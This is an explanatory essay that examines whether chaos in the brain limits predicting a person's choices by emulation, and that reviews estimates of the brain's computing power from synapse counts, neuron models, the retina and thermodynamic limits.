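Nobody can restart a living brain from a saved state, so experimenters have to look for the immediate effects of a disturbance. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) found that one extra spike in a neuron in the part of the rat cortex that receives signals from the whiskers produces about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. Activity can't keep multiplying at that rate, so other signals, such as those from inhibitory neurons, must offset much of the growth.

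London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in ways unrelated to what the animal senses. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the number of spikes over a period matters more than their exact timing. If they are right, a forecaster could mispredict many individual spikes without losing the information that matters for behaviour.

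Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to trigger a few spikes in single neurons of awake, resting mice. About 15 per cent of the recorded neighbours fired more within 132 milliseconds, and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. A program given the other neurons' activity could identify the stimulated neuron about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 25 per cent for guessing. This information disappeared soon after the stimulation ended.

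Ribeiro and colleagues think the cortex works near a critical point, where each spike leads on average to about one more. A disturbance can then spread widely without growing forever. Their experiment confirms that a few spikes affect activity in an awake brain, but doesn't show that they change it permanently. The signal might have faded because the spikes' effects died out, or because those effects became too mixed with other activity for the program to recognise.

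### Chaos during behaviour

Researchers have found both stable and chaotic activity in the cortex, depending partly on what they measure. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons in mice that were feeling with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. *Focal thalamic infrared neural stimulation propagates dynamical transformations in auditory cortex* reports signs of chaos in some neurons of the auditory cortex.

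Brain activity related to a choice can be stable even after a large disturbance. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes an experiment in which researchers used light to disturb the frontal cortex of mice preparing to lick left or right. The activity quickly returned to the pattern for the original choice or switched to the pattern for the other. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* describes a network model, trained on data from mice, that also settles into one of two stable states, one for each choice.

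In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fitted network models to recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. The largest Lyapunov exponent rose towards zero as the monkeys went from preparing to moving, which puts the movement near the edge of chaos. The activity in each reach ended at a stable point that differed with the direction of the reach. This suggests that the motor cortex can produce a dependable result without following a perfectly repeatable path, although the recordings covered only some of its neurons.

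Models at a larger scale look even more stable. *Task-induced topological and geometrical changes in whole-brain dynamics predict cognitive individual differences* fitted a model to the brain scans of each of 537 people and found no evidence of chaos, either at rest or during a memory task. But these scans measure slow changes in blood flow across whole regions, so the models would probably miss chaos among individual spikes.

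Recordings of spikes may not settle the question either. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) varied how abruptly neurons in simulated networks began a spike. When spikes began gradually, many neurons contributed to the chaos most of the time, but when they began abruptly, the network was nearly stable for long periods, interrupted by short bursts of intense chaos involving only a few neurons. The firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes barely changed, so an experimenter who saw only the spikes could easily confuse the two networks.

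A network with a negative Lyapunov exponent can still change course if someone removes a single spike. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) describes this behaviour as "stable chaos". The negative exponent shows only that the network recovers from infinitely small disturbances, and removing a spike may be too large a disturbance for that to apply.

Whether the cortex is chaotic may also depend on what it is doing. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) found that in a standard model of a randomly connected network, stronger outside input gradually shrinks the chaotic fluctuations and eventually eliminates them. The evidence so far suggests that small disturbances can quickly change which neurons fire, but the activity behind a choice or a movement is often much steadier.

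### Unpredictable for any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict reliably, even for a machine with unlimited intelligence. Some uncertainty about the state of the brain always remains, and wherever the brain is chaotic, that uncertainty grows.

*Chaos in Humans* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects evidence on chaos from single neurons up to whole brains. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Below 9 flashes a second, every flash produced the same response. Above 9, the response repeated every two flashes, above 12 every four, and above 15 it became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells was chaotic until the animal recognised a smell, then became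 regular.

The evidence for whole brains is less clear. Scalp electrode recordings look chaotic during an epileptic seizure, when an error doubles in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. No one has shown that random events among atoms are amplified all the way up to behaviour. If activity at some level in between is stable, random events below that level average out and don't affect John's choice of dish.

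Heninger and Johnson also argue that chaos could make an emulation much more difficult. A neuron-level emulation replaces each neuron with a model that has only a few variables. They think this may fail if the neuron itself is chaotic, because no simple model would be good enough. The emulation would then have to represent proteins, and if proteins also amplified smaller uncertainties, it would have to represent atoms. Each finer level would require far more computing power.

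This follows if the emulation has to reproduce what one particular neuron will do next. Sandberg and Bostrom's lower standard requires only behaviour the original might have shown. To meet it, replacing the molecular details with random numbers that have the right statistics may be enough. Nolte and colleagues modelled synaptic failures this way. Their method can't predict which synapse will fail in a real rat, but synapses in the model fail as often as the experiments suggest.

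Heninger and Johnson anticipate this reply, pointing out that the statistics of a chaotic system can also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Random numbers with fixed statistics might then give the emulation the wrong habits as well as the wrong spikes. It is still unknown whether this happens in brains and how much it affects behaviour.

### Stable behaviour from unstable spikes

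Chaotic activity can have reliable averages. *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, describes a model of this kind. The researchers gave a chaotic network information about where an object might be. Different neurons represented different directions, and the firing switched irregularly between them. But over time, each neuron's share of the activity came close to the correct probability for its direction.

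A group of neurons can be steady even when the individual neurons aren't. The Brief's *Why chaotic brains produce smooth, stable thoughts* (2026) summarises a study by Jan Bauer and colleagues, in which chaos roughened the fine details of a network's activity but left its broad pattern intact. If John's choice of breakfast depends on the broad pattern, errors in individual spikes may cancel out before they affect it.

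The effects of small disturbances in the brain are less likely to cancel out when a decision is close. Suppose one stable pattern of activity leads John to choose the omelette and another leads him to choose the pho. If he strongly prefers the omelette this morning, an extra spike probably won't matter, because his brain will settle into the same pattern anyway. If he is almost exactly undecided, it might tip him towards the pho. Chaos would then make close decisions unpredictable, but not easy ones.

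Forecasters can allow for this by running the simulation many times with slightly different starting states. If the emulated John makes the omelette in 300 of 1,000 runs, they can give it a probability of 30 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. They no longer know which dish he will make, but they have a distributional prediction that may be accurate.

Running an emulation a thousand times would take a thousand times as much computing as running it once. A neighbour who had noted John's last 1,000 breakfasts and counted 300 omelettes could get the same 30 per cent by hand. The emulation would do better if something in John's brain last night that the neighbour couldn't observe still affected his choice in the morning. But if the important fact was that he had watched a film about Vietnam, she could add that to her notes.

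### The detailed simulation fails too

If chaos makes small errors in modelling John's brain grow until they affect his choice of dish, no method, including a brain-scale simulation, can predict that choice exactly the night before. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), even a copy of the brain as accurate as physics allows would stop matching the original's chaotic behaviour within about a second. The limit depends on the initial error and the Lyapunov time, but no realistic values would extend it to eight hours.

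If chaos doesn't affect his choice of dish, an exact prediction may still be possible. A forecaster then has less reason to simulate the details that the chaos scrambles, because the choice doesn't depend on them. The choice might still depend on many other details, such as the strengths of particular synapses, and we can't work out from the chaos how many of those a prediction needs.

Either way, chaos doesn't support premise 4, that the simulation must be about as detailed as a brain. Even if an exact prediction requires a detailed simulation, no agent can get an exact prediction by building that simulation if nothing is sufficient for one. A detailed simulation might be most useful for predicting a very short time ahead, before the errors have grown, if the scan and the calculation could finish within that time.

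AI Impacts suggests that rules of thumb may predict people better over longer horizons than a simulation of all their neurons. We often predict what someone will do by imagining ourselves in their position. This uses our own whole brain, but we don't need to copy theirs or know when their neurons fire.

### Forecasting the weather without simulating the air

The atmosphere is also chaotic, and nobody has a formula for next week's weather. If premises 3 and 4 held for every such system, a forecaster would have to simulate the air in full detail. Instead, weather services divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate average values for each, such as temperature, pressure and wind. Near the ground, a cell 10 kilometres wide, 10 kilometres long and 100 metres deep contains about 2.5 × 10³⁵ molecules. The model represents them with a few numbers, and its forecast is ready days before the weather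 arrives.

A weather model is still a step-by-step simulation, so it supports part of premise 3. But it is much coarser than the air itself. As with the cellular automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified, the summary variables follow their own rules, at least approximately. Forecasters add corrections for things too small for the model's cells to represent, such as individual clouds.

Chaos limits how much forecasts gain from better measurements. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast is useful until the error is eight times its initial size. The forecast is then useful for three doublings, or six days, and halving the initial error adds only two more days. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially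 harder.

For the same reason, forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 35 of 50 runs, they can give a 70 per cent chance of rain. For dates more than about ten days ahead, forecasters do better with the climate record than with a simulation. A more detailed model started from the same measurements can extend that limit only slightly.

Some forecasters have now replaced the physical equations as well. A learned weather model finds patterns in decades of past weather and uses them to predict the next state of the atmosphere, often six hours at a time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. At launch, the centre reported that the learned model was up to 20 per cent better than the physics-based one on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy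 per forecast.

The learned model still depends on simulation. It learns from a record of past weather that researchers produced by combining observations with a physics-based model, and it needs a similar estimate of the current weather to start from. It uses less compute only after other people have done that work. The same chaos also limits how far ahead it can predict.

Weather forecasters know the physical laws that their summary variables approximately follow, and they have decades of measurements from all over the world. Nobody knows equivalent laws for John's thoughts or has measured his brain that thoroughly. But a learned model of John could start from records of what people do, which are much easier to collect than records of their neurons.

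## How is the brain's computing power estimated from neurons and synapses?

A forecaster who simulated John Smith's neurons, instead of learning from records of his breakfasts, would need a computer that could finish before he started cooking. How fast it must be depends on how much arithmetic it takes to simulate a second of brain activity. The commonest estimate counts the spikes that arrive at synapses:

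operations per second = synapses × average spikes per second × operations per spike arriving at a synapse

People have made this calculation since at least the 1980s, with results from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith found that the results differ mainly because people assumed different numbers of synapses and firing rates. The estimates share a method, so their rough agreement is not independent evidence that the method works.

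### From 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith's own version uses these numbers:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike arriving at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The range for synapses comes from the number of neurons, which Carlsmith rounds up to 10¹¹, and the number of synapses on each. Synapses are harder to count than neurons. They are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so researchers can see them only with an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death.

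The best evidence for the firing rate is indirect. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the brain's energy supply can support an average of 0.16 spikes a second for neurons in the cortex. Even with assumptions that all underestimated the energy a spike uses, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Direct recordings often give higher rates, but they may be biased because electrodes easily miss neurons that rarely fire. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. If Lennie was wrong and the average is 10 spikes a second, the top of Carlsmith's range rises to 10¹⁸.

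The number of operations per spike is the least certain factor. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the weight of the synapse, so the computer only has to add the weight to the voltage. The numbers needn't be very precise. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths, whereas a standard floating-point number has 32 bits.

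But a real synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds as channels in the membrane open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for this. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 is a safety margin rather than a measurement. It covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for anything else Carlsmith might have missed.

The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, even if most are receiving no spikes. Some simulators avoid this by updating neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrives.

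### Working out when a neuron fires

A simulation also has to work out when each neuron will fire, which can take about as much computation as processing the spikes that arrive at synapses. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the computer may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more. On Carlsmith's figures, a synapse receives a spike about once a second at most.

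Carlsmith compares several models of a neuron:

| Model | Operations per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, with one equation for voltage and one for recovery after a spike | 13 per millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the main ion channels | 120 per tenth of a millisecond | about 10¹⁷ |

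For the last row, 120 operations × 10,000 steps a second × 10¹¹ neurons is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Even for a given model, the computation needed depends on the accuracy the forecaster wants. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the Izhikevich model can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond with smaller time steps.

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary, and uses it for the top of his range. Simpler models have done well in some tests, including one that predicted 96 per cent of a more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. But many of these tests inject current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, where most signals arrive. Nobody can record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, so it is hard to tell how well any model would do there.

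Dendrites matter because they can combine signals before passing them on. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the study, suggested that their branching shape limits how much computing this can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites adds them up in 1,000 operations and spends another 10 on a rule that turns the sum into an output, making 1,010. A model with ten dendritic branches applies a similar rule to 100 inputs on each branch, then combines the ten results in the cell body:

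10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120

The branches add only 11 per cent to the compute required. A tree can't have more such branches than inputs, and even with one branch per input, the compute rises only about elevenfold.

But this example counts all 1,000 inputs at every step, whereas Carlsmith's synapse estimate counts only the spikes that arrive. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike a second, the neuron receives only about one spike per millisecond. Updating 100 branches every millisecond could then multiply the computing required by 100 or more. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing a neuron's firing requires.

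### A deep network for a single neuron

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the rat cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict the model neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond.

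In their 2020 preprint, which Carlsmith discusses, the network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. The difficulty came mostly from the NMDA receptor, a type of synaptic receptor whose effect depends on the surrounding voltage. When the researchers removed these receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. In the published version, modelling the full neuron took five to eight layers.

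Carlsmith estimated how much compute the seven-layer network needs. For each millisecond, the first layer does about 5.7 million multiplications (1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels) and as many additions, and the other six layers together do about 3.4 million of each. That is roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

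That total probably overstates what even very accurate neuron models need. It treats every neuron like one of the largest in the cortex, although most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each. The network was also only the first one that worked, and Beniaguev and his colleagues said a much smaller one might exist. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes one. Its model has slowly fading memories and two stages of processing, like a neuron with dendrites. It matched the same detailed neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the earlier network. At one multiplication and one addition per number per millisecond, the whole brain would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the earlier total.

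The seven-layer network was itself a shortcut that ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed model it imitated, because it reproduced the neuron's output without calculating the currents in every part of the cell. A forecaster could use this kind of coarse-graining inside each neuron in a simulation of John.

The amount of computing needed to predict a neuron also differs from the amount of useful computing the neuron does. Carlsmith makes a similar point about hurricanes: using a supercomputer to predict one doesn't mean that the hurricane can do whatever the supercomputer can. A computer may be able to match a brain at its tasks without getting every spike right. An emulation has more reason to imitate each neuron closely, although chaos would soon make its spikes differ from John's anyway.

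### Learning and slower signals

The estimate so far treats synapses as fixed, so it leaves out learning. Many models of learning use a Hebbian rule, which updates each synapse's weight based on the activity on both sides of it. Each update takes perhaps three to five operations. Training artificial networks by gradient descent, the usual method, takes roughly twice as much computation as running them. Other changes in the brain are too slow to add much computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small outgrowths on dendrites where synapses form disappear and reappear over two weeks.

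Carlsmith's best guess is that learning takes between 1 and 100 operations per spike, the same range he uses for the synapse. But nobody knows how the brain learns. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that it may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and the brain has far more channels than synapses. Some learning rules might also need updates every millisecond, which would require at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

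The slower chemical signals between neurons probably add little. For example, a neuron may have to fire about 400 spikes to release one packet of the chemicals called neuropeptides. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and probably process some information, but by one estimate, a cell that isn't a neuron uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. If simulating a glial cell took as much computing power as simulating a neuron, glia would add about as much to the total as neurons do.

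Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly between cells, could take more compute to simulate than ordinary synapses. One expert told Carlsmith that a simulation can update them at every time step. At a thousand steps a second, they would use most of the compute unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith guesses that they don't add much, mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor, which is weaker evidence than a count of them would be.

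If synapses, firing and learning each take up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total is at most 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith rounds to the nearest power of ten, so he keeps 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as the range for the three combined.

### Enough for the brain's tasks

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his study, lists reasons the true figure might lie outside this range. It could be higher if the exact timing of spikes matters, if dendrites or learning are more complicated than he assumed, or if living tissue does things that digital computers imitate badly. Ray Kurzweil, for example, allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for interactions in the dendrites, and his upper estimate for simulating a person's personality was 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

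The figure could be lower because neurons are noisy and many seem to do similar work, so a computer might not need to represent each one. The brain also had to grow from cells, fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and evolution could not start again with a new design, so an engineer might do the same tasks with less computing. Carlsmith finds these reasons more convincing than the reasons for higher figures, though he adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

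He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a computer to match the human brain's performance at tasks, given the right software, which could be very hard to produce. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10 per cent. These probabilities are his own judgement, informed by more than 30 experts and by other estimates based on the retina, the brain's energy budget and communication within the brain.

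He means tasks such as reading a description of a difficult software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. He doesn't require the computer to be conscious or to continue the life of a particular person. A machine could meet his standard without being able to predict what John will make for breakfast.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between enough computing power and the minimum needed. If the only known bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use half as many. Premise 5 holds that an agent needs *at least* a brain's worth of computing to predict a person. Carlsmith's figures can't establish that, because they aren't minimums even for the brain's own tasks.

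Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly reused the older numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure, or about 3 × 10²² operations a year. It then raises this to 10²⁴ a year for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient, and allows for a hundredfold error either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ operations a second and gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, but treats the brain only as a convenient unit for comparing amounts of computing.

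*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. The brain doesn't have the energy to fire all its neurons anywhere near that fast. With Carlsmith's average rates, the same calculation gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

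### What an emulation costs

Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to emulate a brain, which is closer to what a forecaster would need for John. For each level of detail, they multiplied the number of parts by the operations needed to update one part and by the number of updates a second:

| Level | Parts to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
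| 3. Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Currents and voltages | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6. Neurotransmitters and metabolic products | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteins | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
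| 9. Places of complexes in the cell | 10²¹ states | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The last column gives the totals as printed in the source. The level 4 total seems to be an error, because 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ is 10¹⁹.

Most steps down the table multiply the computing power required by a thousand or more, because several factors grow at once. Moving from populations to spiking neurons means a hundred times as many connections, ten times as many operations for each connection and ten times as many updates, so the computing power required rises ten thousandfold. The next step keeps the same number of parts, but each part is now a small compartment of a neuron and takes a hundred times as many operations and ten times as many updates, which is a thousandfold increase. The steps to levels 7 and 8 only add more things to track in each compartment,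 so each needs just ten times more computing power.

The jump to single molecules is by far the largest. The simulation has ten thousand times as many parts, and molecules move so fast that the computer has to update them a billion times as often. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of the atoms in an ion channel typically cover between a trillionth and a billionth of a second, and at most a few millionths. They think simulating even one neuron this way for long enough to be useful is unrealistic.

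Level 4 represents roughly the same things as Carlsmith's synapse count but requires far more computation, mostly because Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection a thousand times a second. If they updated each connection only when a spike arrived, about once a second, the total would fall from 10¹⁹ to 10¹⁶, which is inside Carlsmith's range. Much of the gap between these estimates therefore comes from how the simulation is programmed. Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers "quite debatable" and say that algorithmic shortcuts might reduce them drastically.

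No one knows which row applies to John. At Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop, the neuroscientist John Fiala said that capturing what makes one brain different from another probably takes at least level 4, and that capturing everything a brain's ion channels and proteins contribute probably takes level 6 or finer. Others thought individual traits would need at least level 5. The listed computing requirement rises ten-million-fold between levels 4 and 6, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Running the simulation ahead of John adds little by comparison, since a computer that finishes by dawn has to be only a third faster than one that keeps pace with him.

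### From one brain to all of history

Estimates like these also support the argument that we may be living in a simulation, which interested Cannell. Bostrom set it out in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), using a figure of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for one brain. The low end came from scaling up the retina, and the high end from counting synapses and how often they are active. He had published a similar count in 1998:

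10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷. His 100 signals a second is 100 to 1,000 times the average firing rate that Carlsmith considers likely.

To extend the estimate from one brain to all of human history, Bostrom assumed that 100 billion people had lived for an average of 50 years, at about 30 million seconds a year. That makes 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life. Multiplying by the estimated operations per second for one brain gives between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. Bostrom printed 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is about ten times too low.

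The slip doesn't affect his argument. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. At that rate, even the larger, corrected total would take about 15 millionths of a second. He left out most of the computation needed to simulate the rest of the world, because he thought a simulation would need only enough detail to keep the people in it from noticing anything odd.

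Bostrom's total is for simulating as many human lives as there have been, and the simulated people don't have to do what the real ones did. In his calculation, simulating John takes the same amount of computation whether he makes the omelette or the pho. A forecaster has to start the simulation from the state of John's own brain and get his choice right.

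## What do the retina, the energy budget and communication say about the same number?

The low end of Bostrom's range, 10¹⁴ operations a second, came from an estimate based on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, works out how much computing the job takes, and scales up to the whole brain. It doesn't depend on a guess about how many operations each spike needs, so it is a useful check on estimates based on synapse counts. Two other methods start from the brain's energy supply and from the communication between its neurons.

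### Scaling up from the retina

About a million of the retina's neurons, the ganglion cells, send its results to the rest of the brain along the optic nerve. Each one reports on edges or movement in its own patch of the image. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, says that robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, so matching it takes:

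1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴.

The answer depends heavily on how the retina is scaled up to the brain. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Carlsmith compared the retina and the brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and found ratios from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Moravec's figure for the retina could therefore imply anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. The retina also has fewer connections than the cortex, less feedback and probably less ability to learn.

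Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. He estimated that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power of a human brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make them an even match. But nobody has measured that fraction, and if the brain were ten times as powerful as Moravec estimated, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

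He didn't think 10¹⁴ instructions a second was enough to simulate the brain's neurons. Divided among 100 billion neurons, that is only 1,000 instructions a second for each, and a neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed spikes a second. He based his figure on efficient programs that each do the work of about a thousand neurons.

### Predicting the retina's spikes

Neural networks that predict the ganglion cells' spikes need far more computing. Carlsmith looked at two of them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained one on salamander cells responding to natural scenes. A version covering 2,500 cells would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or roughly 10⁷ per cell, so a human retina with a million ganglion cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells for the other, which does about 10⁵ operations for every 0.83 milliseconds. If every cell needed its own copy,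 the retina would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaled up to the brain, the two networks give a range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The networks that predict the retina's spikes need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as Moravec allowed for the retina. He left out some of its functions, such as adapting to changes in light, anticipating motion and suppressing vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Carlsmith would be surprised if these explained the whole difference. Predicting spikes is also a different task from finding edges, and the networks may be larger than they need to be. The salamander network takes in an image of only 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, which sorts colour photographs into 1,000 categories, can process ten much larger images a second with about half as much computing.

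The true figure could also be higher, because the networks make errors and their builders tested them on only a narrow range of images. Carlsmith treats the networks as weak evidence that the brain needs more compute than estimates based on synapse counts.

### From photographs to the visual cortex

Carlsmith also used EfficientNet-B2 for an estimate based on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see. The network takes about 10⁹ operations per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

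It is harder to say how much of the brain does the same job. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, but it does much more than sort pictures. In mice, for example, some of the neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith's middle guess is that sorting pictures takes 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's. He also guesses that a network fully as good as a person would need 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. Together these guesses give:

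10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Other guesses give a wider range, from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith says he made these inputs up. He also isn't sure the comparison makes sense at all, and likens it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

The same method gives lower figures for some other tasks. Carlsmith reports that Eric Drexler (2019) got 10¹² FLOP/s from speech recognition and 10¹³ from translation, though Carlsmith didn't check either estimate. To get a figure well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from the visual cortex, Carlsmith would have to assume that EfficientNet-B2 does only about a thousandth of the computing needed to match 1 per cent of the cortex's first visual area. He thinks this weakly suggests that the estimates based on synapse counts aren't much too low.

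### How many bits can 20 watts erase?

A third estimate tries to set a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Suppose a computer sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Nobody can then work out the old value from the new one. The bit has fewer possible states than before, and the second law of thermodynamics requires disorder to increase somewhere else to make up for it. The computer therefore has to release some heat, at least:

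E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. The brain is at about 310 kelvins, or 37°C, so each erased bit costs at least:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain uses about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second. Even if all of that went into erasing bits, it could erase no more than:

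20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs at most one floating-point operation to match whatever the brain achieves by erasing one bit. This assumption would easily hold if the brain did arithmetic like an ordinary computer, because combining two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases at least eight bits. At eight bits per operation, 20 watts would allow at most about 9 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Present-day multiplication circuits erase about 512 bits per operation, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

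But a computation doesn't have to erase anything. If a computer adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, it can't recover the numbers it added. If it also keeps the 3, it can subtract to get the 4 back. In principle, a machine can do any computation reversibly like this, with a manageable amount of extra time and memory. If the brain worked this way, matching it might take far more FLOP/s than the number of bits it erases per second.

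Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought it unlikely that the brain relies on reversible computing. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that perception discards a lot of information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain reduces them to a decision such as whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or right. Reversible computing also needs hardware that wastes almost no energy, whereas a single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

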